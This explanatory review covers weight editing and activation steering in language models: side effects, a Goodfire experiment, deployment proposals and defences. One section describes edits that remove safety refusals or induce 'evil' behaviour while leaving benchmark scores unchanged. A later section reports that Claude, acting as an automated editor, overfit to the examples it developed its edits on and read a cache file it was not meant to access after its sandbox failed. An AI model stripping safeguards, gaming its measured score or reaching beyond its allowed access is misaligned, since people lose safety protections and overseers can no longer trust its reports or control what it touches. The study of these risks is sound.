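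Side effects are less predictable than general ability scores suggest. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, strengthening one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though strengthening the second weakened the first. Much of this could be forecast before steering. Similar forecasts might work for weight edits made from the same directions, but that needs to be tested separately.

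*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, from the company Goodfire, shows how readable weights can help an editor avoid side effects. Goodfire had already split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into rank-one components, each labelled with a description of the text that activates it. The task was to destroy the model's ability to predict German without harming its English. Training one number, the multiplier on a component labelled as German, achieved this with about 4 tokens of German text. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do as well. The comparison favours Goodfire's method, since splitting and labelling the weights had already used a lot of German text.

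The researcher had mistakenly set the training process to protect only English, and the adapters usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well as German. An earlier version that changed 16 components did the same, because most of those components responded to foreign languages in general, as their labels showed. Changing only the German component left French and Spanish almost intact but still harmed Italian, and a closer look showed that the component wasn't purely German. The labels made the fault easier to find, but the editor still had to test other languages.

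Simpler methods sometimes work better than a weight edit. Hennara and colleagues found that on handwritten English, a text-replacement rule that fixed the spacing raised the practice score by 0.021, while the weight edit gained about 60% as much. On Arabic documents, a rule that converted the output format gained 0.085, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the edits. They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which prompting or finetuning often did better than steering. Brief retraining was enough to correct emergent misalignment. A weight edit makes most sense when no simple rule can fix the output, good examples are scarce, or the developer needs to preserve what the model learned in an earlier finetune.

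### What researchers propose for deployed systems

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly recommended weight edits as an addition to training. Glass and colleagues express "cautious optimism" about using edits before a model's release, particularly where they make the model safer than training alone does, and advise retesting the behaviour after any further training. Perin and colleagues, two of whom work at Google and Google DeepMind, say edits should ideally work with the standard systems for running and finetuning models. The Goodfire researcher hopes that training on labelled components will give developers finer control over what models learn.

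Hennara and colleagues, at the company Misraj, see such editing as a fast way to diagnose and patch behaviour, with a person setting the objective, rather than as a replacement for training. The experiments behind all of these proposals mostly used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the papers reports an edit to a commercial product.

### Edits that remove safeguards

A method that can lower a harmful trait can usually raise it too. Perin and colleagues reversed the sign of their edit, which increased Llama's score for "evil" from 0 to 63 out of 100 with no prompt asking for it. The model's MMLU score stayed at 68.3% and its mathematics score fell by less than one point, so someone who tested only those abilities before using the model would have missed the change. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* also used its method to induce misalignment, and the refusal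 edit that Glass and colleagues studied disabled a safeguard for nearly all harmful requests.

People who have an open-weight model can already remove its safety training by finetuning it on harmful examples, so weight editing adds less new danger there. It does make the removal cheaper and require less data. Keeping the weights private gives a company better protection against outsiders, but not against anyone who can change the stored model.

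Developers can make such edits harder. Glass and colleagues cite two defences from 2025, one that trains a model while simulating the removal of its refusal direction and another that spreads the refusal signal more widely. Both block attacks that work by steering away from refusal. They may also make the model harder to repair with the same tools if it starts refusing harmless requests.

### Models that edit other models

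Success would also let capable models change other models with little human work, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude have begun to do in experiments with weight-space programming. But an automated editor may improve its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In the experiments by Hennara and colleagues, Claude's gains shrank on practice examples it had not used to develop the edits, from 0.25 to 0.09 on English documents and from 0.114 to almost zero on Arabic documents.

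More computing time didn't reliably help. Claude usually settled on one or two kinds of edit early and spent much of the remaining budget refining or confirming them. It was also hard to control what Claude could access. The software meant to isolate its code couldn't start on the rented machines, and in one run Claude read a file from the machine's cache that the researchers hadn't meant to provide. The private test data was on another computer, so this didn't expose the answers.

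Hennara and colleagues propose that a person should approve the editor's diagnosis and objective before it changes anything, then choose among two or three kinds of edit. The person would also freeze the finished edit and run the final test, so that the editor couldn't keep adjusting its work to the test examples. They have not yet tried this procedure.
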